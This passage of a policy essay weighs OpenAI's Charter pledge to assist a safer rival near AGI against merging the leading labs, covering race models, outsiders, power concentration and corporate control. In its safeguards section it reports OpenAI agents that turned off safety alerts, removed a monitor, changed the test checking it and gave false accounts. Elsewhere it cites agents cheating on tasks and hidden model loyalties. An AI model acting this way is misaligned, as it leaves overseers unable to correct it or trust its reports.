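| What other countries get | Nothing specific | New models for those that cooperate, in Altman's version |

OpenAI would still have to negotiate the terms of its help under the clause. But labs that cannot agree on a merger go back to competing, while OpenAI would remain bound by its promise to stop even if the talks broke down over, say, how many researchers to lend. This makes the clause a much bigger sacrifice than a merger, and also more useful if time is short, because OpenAI could stop in a day while a merger might take years.

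OpenAI's promise in the Charter was an offer to act alone, so it did not need an international organisation or anyone else's signature. Most of the other proposals depend on everybody acting together. Hassabis, for instance, supports a pause only if all the other big companies agree to one.

The clause also settles who would lead, a question that could prevent a merger. 虎嗅网 asks whether OpenAI would accept a joint body led by Google, or Google one led by OpenAI. Under the clause, the rival that got close first would continue its work with OpenAI's help. Its employees would keep their managers, and nobody would have to combine two research programmes at the most dangerous moment. OpenAI's shareholders would fare worst. A merger would give them a stake in the combined business, but under the clause they would own a company that had given up the most valuable thing it was trying to make. The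 rival's owners would gain a great deal without paying for it.

The safety benefit of OpenAI's promise depends on how far the labs that made no such promise are behind the leader. Suppose Anthropic is one month ahead of OpenAI and three months ahead of Google. If OpenAI stops competing and assists Anthropic, Anthropic's lead over its nearest competitor grows from one month to three, giving it two more months for testing, plus whatever OpenAI's people and chips can add. If Google is instead level with OpenAI, Anthropic gets the people and chips but no extra time. A merger of all three would end the competition among them, though labs outside it could still catch up. Either arrangement might also raise antitrust problems, since it would be an agreement between competitors to stop competing with each other.

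### Applying the clause in late 2026

AGI now looks close enough for the example trigger to be a serious possibility. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. All the update's authors expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

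These figures need adjusting before they can be compared with the Charter. They cover about thirteen months, while the Charter's example covers two years, so the chance over the longer period should be higher. The standard they use, beating top experts at virtually everything, is also harder to meet than outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work". Both adjustments raise the probability, probably past one half even for the group's more cautious members. However, much valuable work is physical, and if AGI has to lay bricks and care for patients, slow progress in robotics could delay it.

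The group has a reputation for short timelines, but others have moved in the same direction. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026). Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of AI predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and found that most forecasters had underestimated AI.

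All of this concerns the field as a whole, but to use the clause, OpenAI would need to know one particular rival's chance of success. The obvious candidate is Anthropic. The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first among public models at its highest setting (*Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, November 2026). On ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, Fable scored 79 percent with the standard setup, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, November 2026). However, ARC Prize, which organises the test, said Astra became the first model to reach 100 percent when it used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, November 2026).

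Anthropic therefore has a small lead, but it depends partly on how the test is run, and the next release could reverse it. Public rankings also leave out unreleased models. In September, these included the models whose training OpenAI had paused, as Constantin reported.

Anthropic would have a good claim to be safety-conscious. 虎嗅网 reports that it recently sent US legislators a draft bill that would let the Commerce Department intervene in a model's training or use if the model might cause over a billion dollars of damage, or kill or seriously injure 50 people. The draft also calls for independent safety assessments at least twice a year. OpenAI has also chosen Anthropic and Google as its partners in the planned Standards Authority, so it would be awkward for OpenAI to call either of them reckless.

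The evidence about Anthropic's models is less favorable. They were among the models that broke into other companies' systems during the year. When the security startup Gray Swan tested how often AI agents cheat on their tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Astra in 0.8 percent (*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, December 2026). OpenAI could cite those results as a reason to keep competing, but the Charter's promise to assist a rival does not require the rival to be safer than OpenAI.

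The term "value-aligned" gives OpenAI more room to object. Some employees heard the name "Eliezer plan" as a dig at Anthropic. If OpenAI's leaders believe that Anthropic wants sole control of advanced AI, they could say in good faith that Anthropic is not value-aligned. But nobody has reported Altman making that accusation openly, and it would seem inconsistent with the joint work on standards.

That leaves "before we do", which I take from the rankings to be the condition that decides the matter.

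If the promise requires OpenAI to yield to whichever lab will probably finish first, Anthropic's narrow lead might already be enough, and the two companies should be discussing terms. If OpenAI only has to yield to a lab that is well ahead of it, no rival qualifies. OpenAI itself decides which reading applies, and its commercial interests favor the second. But it would have to yield under either reading if Anthropic's models began to improve themselves and OpenAI fell six months behind with no prospect of catching up.

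### Can OpenAI keep the promise and never give ground?

According to 龙, Altman said in October that OpenAI could not give ground while it waited for others to coordinate. This seems at first to conflict with the 2018 promise.

This is arguably consistent with the Charter. OpenAI promised to yield only when a safe rival is on the verge of AGI. The Charter also requires OpenAI to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", on the grounds that advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. 虎嗅网 describes similar reasoning across the industry, in which a lab has to stay competitive to attract the chips, researchers and capital that its safety work needs. A weak OpenAI would also have less to offer the project it eventually assisted. And if it slowed down now, with several other labs close behind, it might lose influence without making anyone else more careful.

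Altman has also shown some willingness to make sacrifices, in words and, with the September pause, in action. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* reports that he told employees the company might slow down and seek coordination with other labs.

The opposing case starts from the purpose of the clause, which was to address exactly the kind of late race that Altman was describing by having OpenAI give ground on its own, without waiting for a general agreement. Altman treated the lack of an agreement as a reason not to give ground. He also listed three ways the race might end. As reported, none of them involves OpenAI stepping aside for a safer competitor, which would be a strange omission if the company still expected to honour the promise.

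A policy of never falling behind also makes the promise less likely to apply. Each time a rival gets close, OpenAI has a reason to speed up, and if it succeeds, the rival is no longer ahead. OpenAI can then truthfully say that nobody has met the condition, while adding to the race that the promise was supposed to end.

Altman's remark is compatible with the Charter's wording, because no rival has clearly met every condition. It is much harder to reconcile with OpenAI's stated reason for the promise. OpenAI could remove most of the doubt by stating how large a rival's lead would have to be, who outside the company would measure it, and what help OpenAI would give on the first day.

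## Whether one developer would be safer than several

OpenAI's 2018 promise and the Demis plan share an assumption, that a lab with no close rival would take more care. For a merger, the safety argument has five parts:

1. Rivalry makes labs spend less on safety than they would choose alone.
2. A merger would end that rivalry.
3. The merged body would use the time it gained to make its models safer.
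4. The developers left outside would be too far behind to restart the race.
5. Other people could hold the merged body to account.

If any of the first four claims is false, a merger would do much less to stop a lab from losing control of its AI. The last claim is about a different danger, that the people who run the merged body keep control of the AI but misuse it.

### Why a race makes labs less careful

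*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and µ, and then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

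How much a team is tempted to cut corners depends on µ, the importance of skill relative to risk-taking, and on e, the enmity between teams. When µ is large, a team gains little by skimping on precautions. Enmity is how much the teams mind losing to each other. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

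Suppose lab A has a capability of 0.8 and lab B has 0.5, both labs know this, and enmity is 1. If A takes every precaution, it scores −0.2 (0.8 minus a safety level of 1), and B can beat it with any safety level below 0.7. Each lab therefore cuts its precautions in response to the other until A's safety level falls to 0.3. A then scores 0.5, which B could match only by taking no precautions at all. A finishes first, with a 70 percent chance of disaster. If enmity were 0.5, losing would matter less to B, so A could keep its safety level at 0.6 and the chance of disaster would be 40 percent. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

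Armstrong and colleagues then average over all the capabilities the teams might have. With n teams, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en) if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if everyone knows everything. Both formulas apply when µ is no larger than e. With µ and e both equal to 1, they give these results:

| Number of teams | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any capability | Chance of disaster if everyone knows every capability |
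|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

When teams have no information about capability, extra teams raise the risk because each one is less likely to win and so has less to lose by being reckless. Knowing rivals' capabilities makes the risk worse, because a team that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions. More teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With the importance of skill (µ) at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is about 2 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. Still, "Racing to the Precipice" recommends mergers to reduce both the number of teams and the enmity between them.

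A lone team in this model wins whatever its score, so it chooses total safety and the chance of disaster is zero. But that result follows from the assumptions that precautions have no drawback except that a team may lose the race, that any team can be totally safe if it goes slowly enough, and that no investors are waiting for a return. The model explains well how rivalry erodes safety, but its assumptions already imply that a merged lab would be careful.

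Later work has found the same tendency under different assumptions. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, a larger part of the total goes into speed. Above a certain number, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda's explanation, in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, is that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

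There is less evidence from real behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid more immediately but built up a risk to themselves. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on their group. Their opponents' behaviour and a fear of falling behind pushed participants towards the unsafe option, in addition to any taste for risk. Unlike companies, the participants had no safety department and no reputation to protect, so the experiment is better evidence about human instincts than about how companies behave.

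Rivalry probably makes the labs less careful than they would like to be, but nobody has measured by how much. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said he too would prefer a pause if every competitor joined, but that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". But OpenAI paused training in September while its rivals carried on.

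### How much rivalry a merger would remove

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how the risk changes with the number of labs. Its model starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to put into making its AI more capable. A lab that goes slower gives safety research more time to catch up, but it collects its profits later and may lose the market to a rival.

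With N labs, each one accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the cumulative danger by at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π. Here r is the monthly discount rate, π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner, and κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's chance of winning. For three labs, the threshold is about 8.3 percent a month, of which 7.5 points come from the competition term, κ(N − 1)π. With one lab, that term is zero and the threshold falls to r, which is 0.25 percent.

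Gan starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, in which three racing labs get through the period in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance falls to 53 percent with two labs and rises to 81 percent with four or five. It falls to 6 percent under a common rule that sets the same pace for every lab, chosen to maximise their joint profits, and a single lab would have the same threshold as that rule. These figures are illustrative, since the 75 percent is an input and many people would put it far lower. When Gan starts from 25 percent instead, the common rule lowers the risk to about 4 percent.

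In these figures, going from two labs to one matters much more than going from three to two. A merger of OpenAI and Anthropic that left Google outside would achieve less than a third of the possible reduction in risk. It could even increase the risk, because in an earlier model by Polborn (2025), the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and further competitors make everyone less reckless. Polborn also co-wrote the three-author paper which found that more firms make the race riskier. The results conflict because the models make different assumptions, so it would be unwise to count on a partial merger.

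Even after a complete merger, teams inside the single project could still race one another, as Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out. But they would be competing for promotion and chips, and a director who wanted more testing could order it. A joint venture that trained only the base model would leave much more rivalry.

Gan's common rule also leaves the labs separate, and it achieves as much as a merger would. The model therefore supports a binding speed limit as strongly as it supports the Demis plan. It does not support one lab slowing down alone, because if one of the three adopts the careful pace, its rivals slow only part of the way. The risk then falls to 57 percent, a reduction 27 percent as large as the one the common rule achieves.

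Separate labs might even restrain themselves without a rule requiring it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. A disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge. Both firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high enough, the leader waits for safety knowledge to catch up, even with a rival behind it. At levels in between, the firms may do either, depending on what each expects of the other. Restraint is harder to keep up when a firm can hide its progress until release, because it can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

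Information about rivals seems to help in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), whereas Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that it can increase the danger. In their model, teams choose their precautions once, so learning about a close rival can only make them more reckless. By contrast, firms that watch each other over time can slow down together and notice if one of them cheats. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that learns too late that its rival has stopped may never stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, two rivals in some versions of the model go exactly as far as a monopolist would, so a merger would change nothing.

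A merger is therefore most useful where labs cannot verify what their rivals are doing. Members of one organisation do not have to inspect each other's secret models, because they are all working on the same one. That is an advantage today, when companies often keep their strongest models internal for months.

### What the merged lab would do with more time

Most of the benefit of ending the race depends on a willingness to wait for years. To reach the 6 percent figure, Gan's labs put 0.06 percent of their computing power into capability research and take 69 months to get through a period that would otherwise take 18. It is hard to imagine any company doing this. The calculation discounts the future at only 3 percent a year, and investors in a company worth trillions of dollars are unlikely to be that patient. If the common rule may delay the finish by at most 12 months, it can reduce the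 chance of catastrophe only to 47 percent.

The extra time also has to make the models safer. Gan assumes that a year of safety research reduces the danger at every later stage by about 64 percent. If the research achieved nothing, a slower pace would only expose people to dangerous models for longer, and neither racing labs nor a merged lab would choose it.

The merged lab could also move faster. Gan's comparison keeps each lab's computing power the same, but a real merger would pool it. If the pace of research rises with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, three equal labs that combined their chips would move about 1.7 times as fast. To return to the old pace, they would have to cut the share of computing power they use for capability research to a third of what it was. The merger would also bring all their best researchers together and let them read each other's unpublished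 results.

Forethought lists reasons to expect the opposite, mainly that a single project would be more bureaucratic and less inventive. Bureaucratic delay could give safety researchers time, but deciding to test more would be much better, because bureaucracy slows safety work too. Pooling resources need not make development less safe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when there are few competitors, firms with more resources are less likely to cause a disaster, because they can invest in both speed and care.

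The owners of a merged lab would still accept more risk than the public should. The monopolist in *Racing to Ruin* keeps improving its technology until the added risk of losing its own business outweighs the extra profit from the next step. According to *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a monopolist releases a model at the right time for society only if the harm to other people, divided by the harm the company pays for, equals the benefit to customers divided by the company's profit.

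Suppose a new model would earn a merged lab $10 billion and be worth another $30 billion to its users, so that the second ratio is three. If a disaster would do $1 trillion of damage, the lab would have to be liable for $250 billion of it to have enough to lose. If it could pay at most $100 billion, it would release the model too early. A merger might help a little, because a bigger company can pay more, but no company could pay for the worst outcomes.

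A merged lab would also have fewer outsiders able to find its mistakes. Competition gives labs reasons to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025 and published the results. Employees of one company can still criticise each other, but they answer to the same management and may share a mistaken idea about how to make models safe. If everyone then used the merged lab's models, a flaw in them would appear in hospitals, banks and power grids at the same time.

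The case for fewer labs is that each additional lab is another chance for something to go wrong. If three labs each have an independent 10 percent chance of building an AI that escapes control, the chance that at least one does is 27 percent. To be as safe as a single merged lab with a 10 percent risk, competition and mutual checking would have to reduce each of the three labs' risk to about 3.5 percent, which seems like a lot to expect. But this calculation assumes that a single failure is enough to harm everyone. If the other labs' AI could help contain an escaped system, having several labs would look better.

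On balance, a merged lab would be better able to take its time than a lab in a race. Whether it did would depend on its owners, its liability and the goals its managers were given, and a merger by itself changes none of these.

### The developers left outside

A merged lab could slow down only for as long as its lead lasted. Gan's common rule adds 51 months to the period, and no lead in the industry is close to that long.

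The most obvious outsider in the United States is xAI, Elon Musk's lab, now part of SpaceX. Musk conceded that its unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 but expected Grok 5 to overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival...* (November 2026). Things often take longer than Musk forecasts, but xAI has the computing power to keep trying. Its Colossus 2 was the largest AI data centre in operation in September 2026, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

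If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stood aside, xAI might lead the field, and it does not look like the safest leader. In the Gray Swan tests, Grok 4.7 cheated in about half its runs, far more often than Astra or Fable 5.2.

Meta is the other large American outsider. 虎嗅网 reports that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has long worried that heavy regulation would entrench the leading companies. A merger of those companies would worry Meta even more. Meta and xAI both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, along with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The signatories promised internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. But Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. It therefore would not stop Meta or xAI from overtaking a merged lab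 that slowed down.

Chinese developers would be even harder to restrain. The best models with downloadable weights are Chinese, and they are some months behind the strongest American models. Companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash already use Chinese models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt, according to a congressional report covered in The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). If a merged Western lab held back its next model, its customers could switch to Chinese models.

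The true lead is probably larger than it appears from comparisons of public models. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies have internal models far more powerful than the ones they sell. Some outsiders may also have unreleased models better than their public ones, but if the reporting is right, the leaders could be a year or so ahead. That would be enough time for a serious round of testing, but far less than the years in Gan's calculation.

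The lead would also shrink if outsiders could learn from the merged lab. In Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, critics of the idea of an AI race argue that AI knowledge is "leaky", because competitors quickly copy and reverse-engineer it. Competitors can also train their own models on the answers of another lab's model, a method called distillation. The merged lab could limit this by not selling its best models, but it would then lose income and keep the most powerful AI for itself.

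*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 projects working towards AGI in 37 countries. Not every developer outside a merger matters, because nearly all of these projects lack the chips to compete at the frontier. But the outcome could depend on the least cautious developer that has enough chips. I think this is the weakest part of the case for a merger among companies alone, because their promise to stop racing each other would not bind anyone else.

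### Whether a merger would calm China or alarm it

A larger American lead could in principle reduce the rivalry. If the United States were two years ahead of China, it could spend one of those years on safety and still finish first. Forethought gives this as a reason pooling Western computing power might, paradoxically, slow the finish.

But China could respond by merging its own labs and might do so faster, since its government has more power over them. It could also try harder to steal the model weights, or blockade Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced AI chips come from. American politicians who had approved a merger to beat China would find it difficult to stop the project just when it was about to succeed.

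The effect on theft is uncertain too. One project would have fewer security systems to protect and could expect more help from American intelligence agencies. But it would also be the most valuable target in the world, and if it were very large, it might employ more people who could leak secrets than the separate labs did. Forethought thinks a single project would keep out small groups more reliably but might not keep out China.

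China's reaction would depend on what its leaders thought the merger was for. People who want the United States to race usually assume a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the best choice for each country whatever the other does. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject that assumption. They argue that racing increases the danger to the country that races and makes its opponent more likely to race too.

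If they are right, a merger that openly slowed its work and let Chinese inspectors confirm the slowdown could calm the rivalry. Chinese officials would also find it easier to check one Western project than five. But a merger that concentrated the West's chips and researchers and then worked under military secrecy would look like a bid for permanent superiority. Altman's version could become either kind of merger, depending on whether China could be one of the cooperating countries.

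### The danger of a single centre of power

If the merger worked and nobody else came close, the people in charge would control the only AI of its kind. Forethought considers this the main reason to oppose centralisation. Its researchers describe several ways one Western project would concentrate power. No competitor would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. The project would have less reason to sell its best models cheaply, or at all, so everyone else would have weaker AI than in a competitive market. It would also work more closely with the US government, leaving fewer independent institutions that could resist either of them.

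In the worst case, this could end in a coup. People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and some refuse. In "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of those soldiers and officials. They worry about AI systems that obey an institution's leaders even when the orders are illegal, and about a small group having sole access to AI that is very good at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

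They also describe secret loyalties, in which someone with access to the training process could make a model behave normally in tests but serve one person's interests when it mattered. If later models learned from that model or relied on it to write their training code, the loyalty could pass to them. With several labs, engineers at one company might discover the loyalty in another company's model, but after a merger, the people most able to find it would work for the person who put it there.

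Damage could also come without any plot. The working paper *The political-economic risks of AI* describes an unlikely but very bad outcome in which AGI concentrates the world economy so heavily that democratic institutions break down. Several competing labs could produce the same result if the profits still went to a few thousand shareholders. A merger would make that result more likely by removing the competition that lowers prices.

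Forethought concludes that a single project is "probably net bad", but says it is very uncertain. One reason is that its researchers expected governments could fairly easily regulate the worst effects of racing among Western labs, but two years later the main American agreement is voluntary and does not mention speed. Another is that they put the chance of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10 percent. Someone who thinks the chance is closer to 50 percent could accept their whole analysis of power and still prefer one project.

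### Four possible safeguards

The founders of a merged body could divide the votes among its parent companies. Suppose three parents held 40, 30 and 30 percent. Under simple majority rule, any two of them could approve a dangerous training run. If approval required 75 percent, all three would have to agree. The same rule would work badly for halting a run that had gone wrong, because one parent could keep it going. A sensible charter would therefore set a high threshold to start a run and a lower one to halt it. But voting rights work only if the vote controls what the staff and the computers do. Forethought asks what would prevent a project from ignoring its own rules once it had become powerful enough, and has seen no convincing answer.

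Outside auditors could look for hidden loyalties and check how the project used its chips. They would need access to the training data, the internal models, and records that nobody inside could alter. Two incidents at OpenAI in October 2026 show why. One of its agents turned off automatic safety alerts while repairing an evaluation system, according to 虎嗅网. Three days later, another removed part of a monitoring system, changed the test that checked for it, and gave a false account of what it had done. Auditors also depend on the industry for work. If there were only one frontier lab, an auditor who upset it would have no other client, so someone other than the lab would have to pay for the audits.

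The merged body could share its models. Forethought suggests a project that does only the first stage of training and the safety testing. It would then have to supply models close to its best to several companies, which would adapt and sell them. Customers would still have a choice of products, and no single seller could cut them off. A related proposal would require a leading lab to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more chips.

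Sharing models is probably the most useful of the four, since outsiders could use strong AI of their own to test and resist the project. But sharing also helps them catch up, so the more widely the merged lab shares its models, the less time it can spend on safety before somebody else overtakes it. Sharing models one generation behind its best might be a workable compromise, though nobody knows how much protection an older model would give against a much better one.

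Finally, each member could have the right to leave with some of the staff and a copy of the weights. Threatening to leave would give a minority influence, but actually leaving could be disastrous, because the members would then be racing from the same position. In the two-lab model in *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, so with no lead it is zero. A safer exit clause would let a member take its money and researchers but only an older model. That would keep some of the pressure on the majority and leave the departing member too far behind to restart the race immediately.

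Forethought returned to these design questions in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) and considered what the best feasible joint government project would look like. It describes most of that work as unfinished, so no tested constitution for a merged lab exists yet.

### How close a merger comes to the outcome Altman rejects

A merged body would have the strongest models and no equal, like the winner in the "Eliezer plan", which Altman called terrible. But its members would have agreed to join, they could negotiate votes and auditors before anyone had decisive power, and the profits would go to more people. The winner of a race would have no reason to offer any of this.

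A merger makes less difference to developers who stay out. A merged lab that wanted several years for safety work would have to keep xAI, Meta and the Chinese labs from overtaking it. It could ask governments to limit their training runs, or use its size to buy up the chips they need. Buying up the chips would amount to the "Eliezer plan" carried out by a group. Government limits would be more legitimate, especially if the merged lab had to obey them too, but then the regulator would be doing much of what the merger was supposed to do.

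### What each form of merger could achieve

Four of the five claims depend on the form a merger takes. The exception is the claim that rivalry makes labs less careful, because it is about the labs as they are now.

| Form | Would rivalry among the members end? | Would they use the time for safety? | Could they keep outsiders from restarting the race? | Could others hold the body to account? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
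| Full merger | Yes, apart from rivalry between teams | Uncertain, because shareholders would still want growth | No | Poorly, since one board would control everything |
| Joint venture for frontier training | Only if it covered all large-scale training | Uncertain, because the parents would want better products to sell | No | Better, since each parent could check the others |
| International laboratory | Yes, if the companies gave up frontier training | More likely, because it would have no shareholders | Only if its member states banned or limited outside projects | Probably best, if no single government dominated |
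| Government-led project | Yes, for the labs it included | Only if safety mattered more to the government than winning | At home, but not abroad | Poorly under one government, better under several |

A full merger is the surest way to stop the three companies from racing each other, but one of the worst ways to limit the power of whoever wins. A joint venture would generally limit power better but do less to stop the race. If it trained every frontier model and its parent companies sold competing products based on them, it would come close to Forethought's design for a project with limited power, though it still couldn't stop xAI or China from racing.

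Only governments can deal with the outsiders, and a project led by the US government could restrain the American ones within months. It would also put the strongest AI and the US military under the same president, a combination that worries researchers who study coups. An international laboratory that included both the United States and China is the only arrangement in which all five claims might be true at once, but it would take the longest to set up. European governments took about five years to get from the first proposal for CERN to its founding, and they were not trying to share a technology that each hoped to use to gain an advantage over the others.

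## What the companies and their owners would have to agree

OpenAI's directors have raised the idea of merging with Anthropic once before, in the days after they dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. They also asked Dario Amodei to replace him as chief executive. Amodei turned down both proposals, according to a Reuters report from the time that 新智元 mentions in its account of the October talk. Press reports said he refused the job because of his position at Anthropic.

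Ilya Sutskever, who was on OpenAI's board when the merger was proposed, testified under oath in October 2025 that the directors had discussed it on a call with Anthropic's leaders. He said the proposal went no further because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. He had not wanted the merger himself, but he remembered other directors as more favourable. Meanwhile, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned, and Altman was back within five days. A merger needs the researchers' support as well as the owners' agreement, because researchers can leave and a lab is worth much less without them.

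The owners' consent is also harder to get than in 2023, when OpenAI's directors owed no duty to investors and Anthropic was a much smaller private company. Under Delaware law, which governs OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet, a company's directors must first approve a merger agreement, and then holders of a majority of the voting shares usually have to agree.

### OpenAI

After the October 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held about 26 percent of the company's shares and Microsoft held about 27 percent. New share sales have since diluted both stakes. The Foundation's power comes from a special voting stock, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors.

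The Foundation would have to approve a merger in writing. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI requires the Foundation's consent for any "Deemed Liquidation Event" and for a sale of material assets. In startup charters, a deemed liquidation event usually includes a merger that leaves the company's existing shareholders with less than half the votes. Anthropic is currently worth more than OpenAI, so an all-share merger at market prices would probably qualify. A joint venture might also need the Foundation's consent if OpenAI handed over its model weights.

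The Foundation must also give the Attorney General 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control. The notice does not count until it includes all the material facts, and the state can hire outside experts to review the deal at the Foundation's expense. Delaware's attorney general set similar conditions. These conditions don't give either attorney general a veto. To stop a merger, they would have to persuade a court, most likely by arguing that the Foundation's directors were neglecting its charitable mission. They would have a decent case if the Foundation gave up control of OpenAI for only its ordinary share of the merged company, because control is a valuable charitable asset.

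According to the memorandum, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. If OpenAI's leaders justified a merger on safety grounds, they would find it hard to argue that the committee had no say in it.

These conditions could change before anyone proposes a merger. OpenAI plans to list its shares in 2027. One observer told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure hindered a listing at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement.

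Microsoft may have two sources of leverage over a merger besides its votes as a shareholder. The first is a 2019 veto over OpenAI mergers. It is unclear whether the veto survived the companies' October 2025 agreement, because their public summary did not mention it. The second is a licence to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032. If a merged lab trained a single model, Microsoft could claim that its licence covered that model too, including the work of Anthropic's researchers. Amazon and Google, which compete with Microsoft in cloud computing and own large stakes in Anthropic, would be unlikely to accept that. The parties would have to buy Microsoft out or limit its licence to models from before the merger.

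### Anthropic

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. It sold about 980 million shares at $83 each and raised roughly $81 billion, the largest share listing on record, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). A trust and the seven co-founders have the power to decide whether the company merges, and the new shareholders have almost no say.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Its single Class T share lets it elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The trustees choose their own successors, so investors cannot vote in new ones who favour a deal. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over management or strategy. They could not order the board to accept or reject a merger, but they could replace directors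 who disagreed with them.

The co-founders act through a company that holds the single Class F share. This share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public. Four of the seven founders are therefore enough to elect the other three directors and decide a shareholder vote on a merger. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares if no majority of the founders can agree, and it lapses once fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days.

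It is less clear who could override the trust. In June, Fortune wrote that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors had the power to terminate it. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found no such power in the company's pre-listing charter and concluded that it must be in the unpublished trust agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the later filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. On that reading, the trust could delay a merger the founders wanted but might not be able to stop it if the employees wanted it too.

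Amazon owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4 percent, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026). Their shares are Class N, which at Anthropic have no vote except where the law requires one. OpenAI also has Class N stock, but the Foundation controls the company through it. Microsoft also bought some of Anthropic's non-voting stock in November, so it would own part of both companies in a merger with OpenAI.

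These investors have more influence as suppliers. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing, and a merged company would take on those promises. Broadcom alone has committed $42 billion in financing to cover Anthropic's rent for chips (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Large supply and loan contracts often let the other side renegotiate when a company changes hands. Anthropic redacted much of its commercial agreements before publishing them, so outsiders cannot tell how many suppliers could hold up a merger this way.

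A joint venture would raise a smaller problem over employees' shares. Anthropic's employees receive Class E shares, which carry votes on a few matters, and they lose the shares if they go to work for a competitor. A venture that OpenAI partly owned might count as a competitor unless Anthropic changed the terms.

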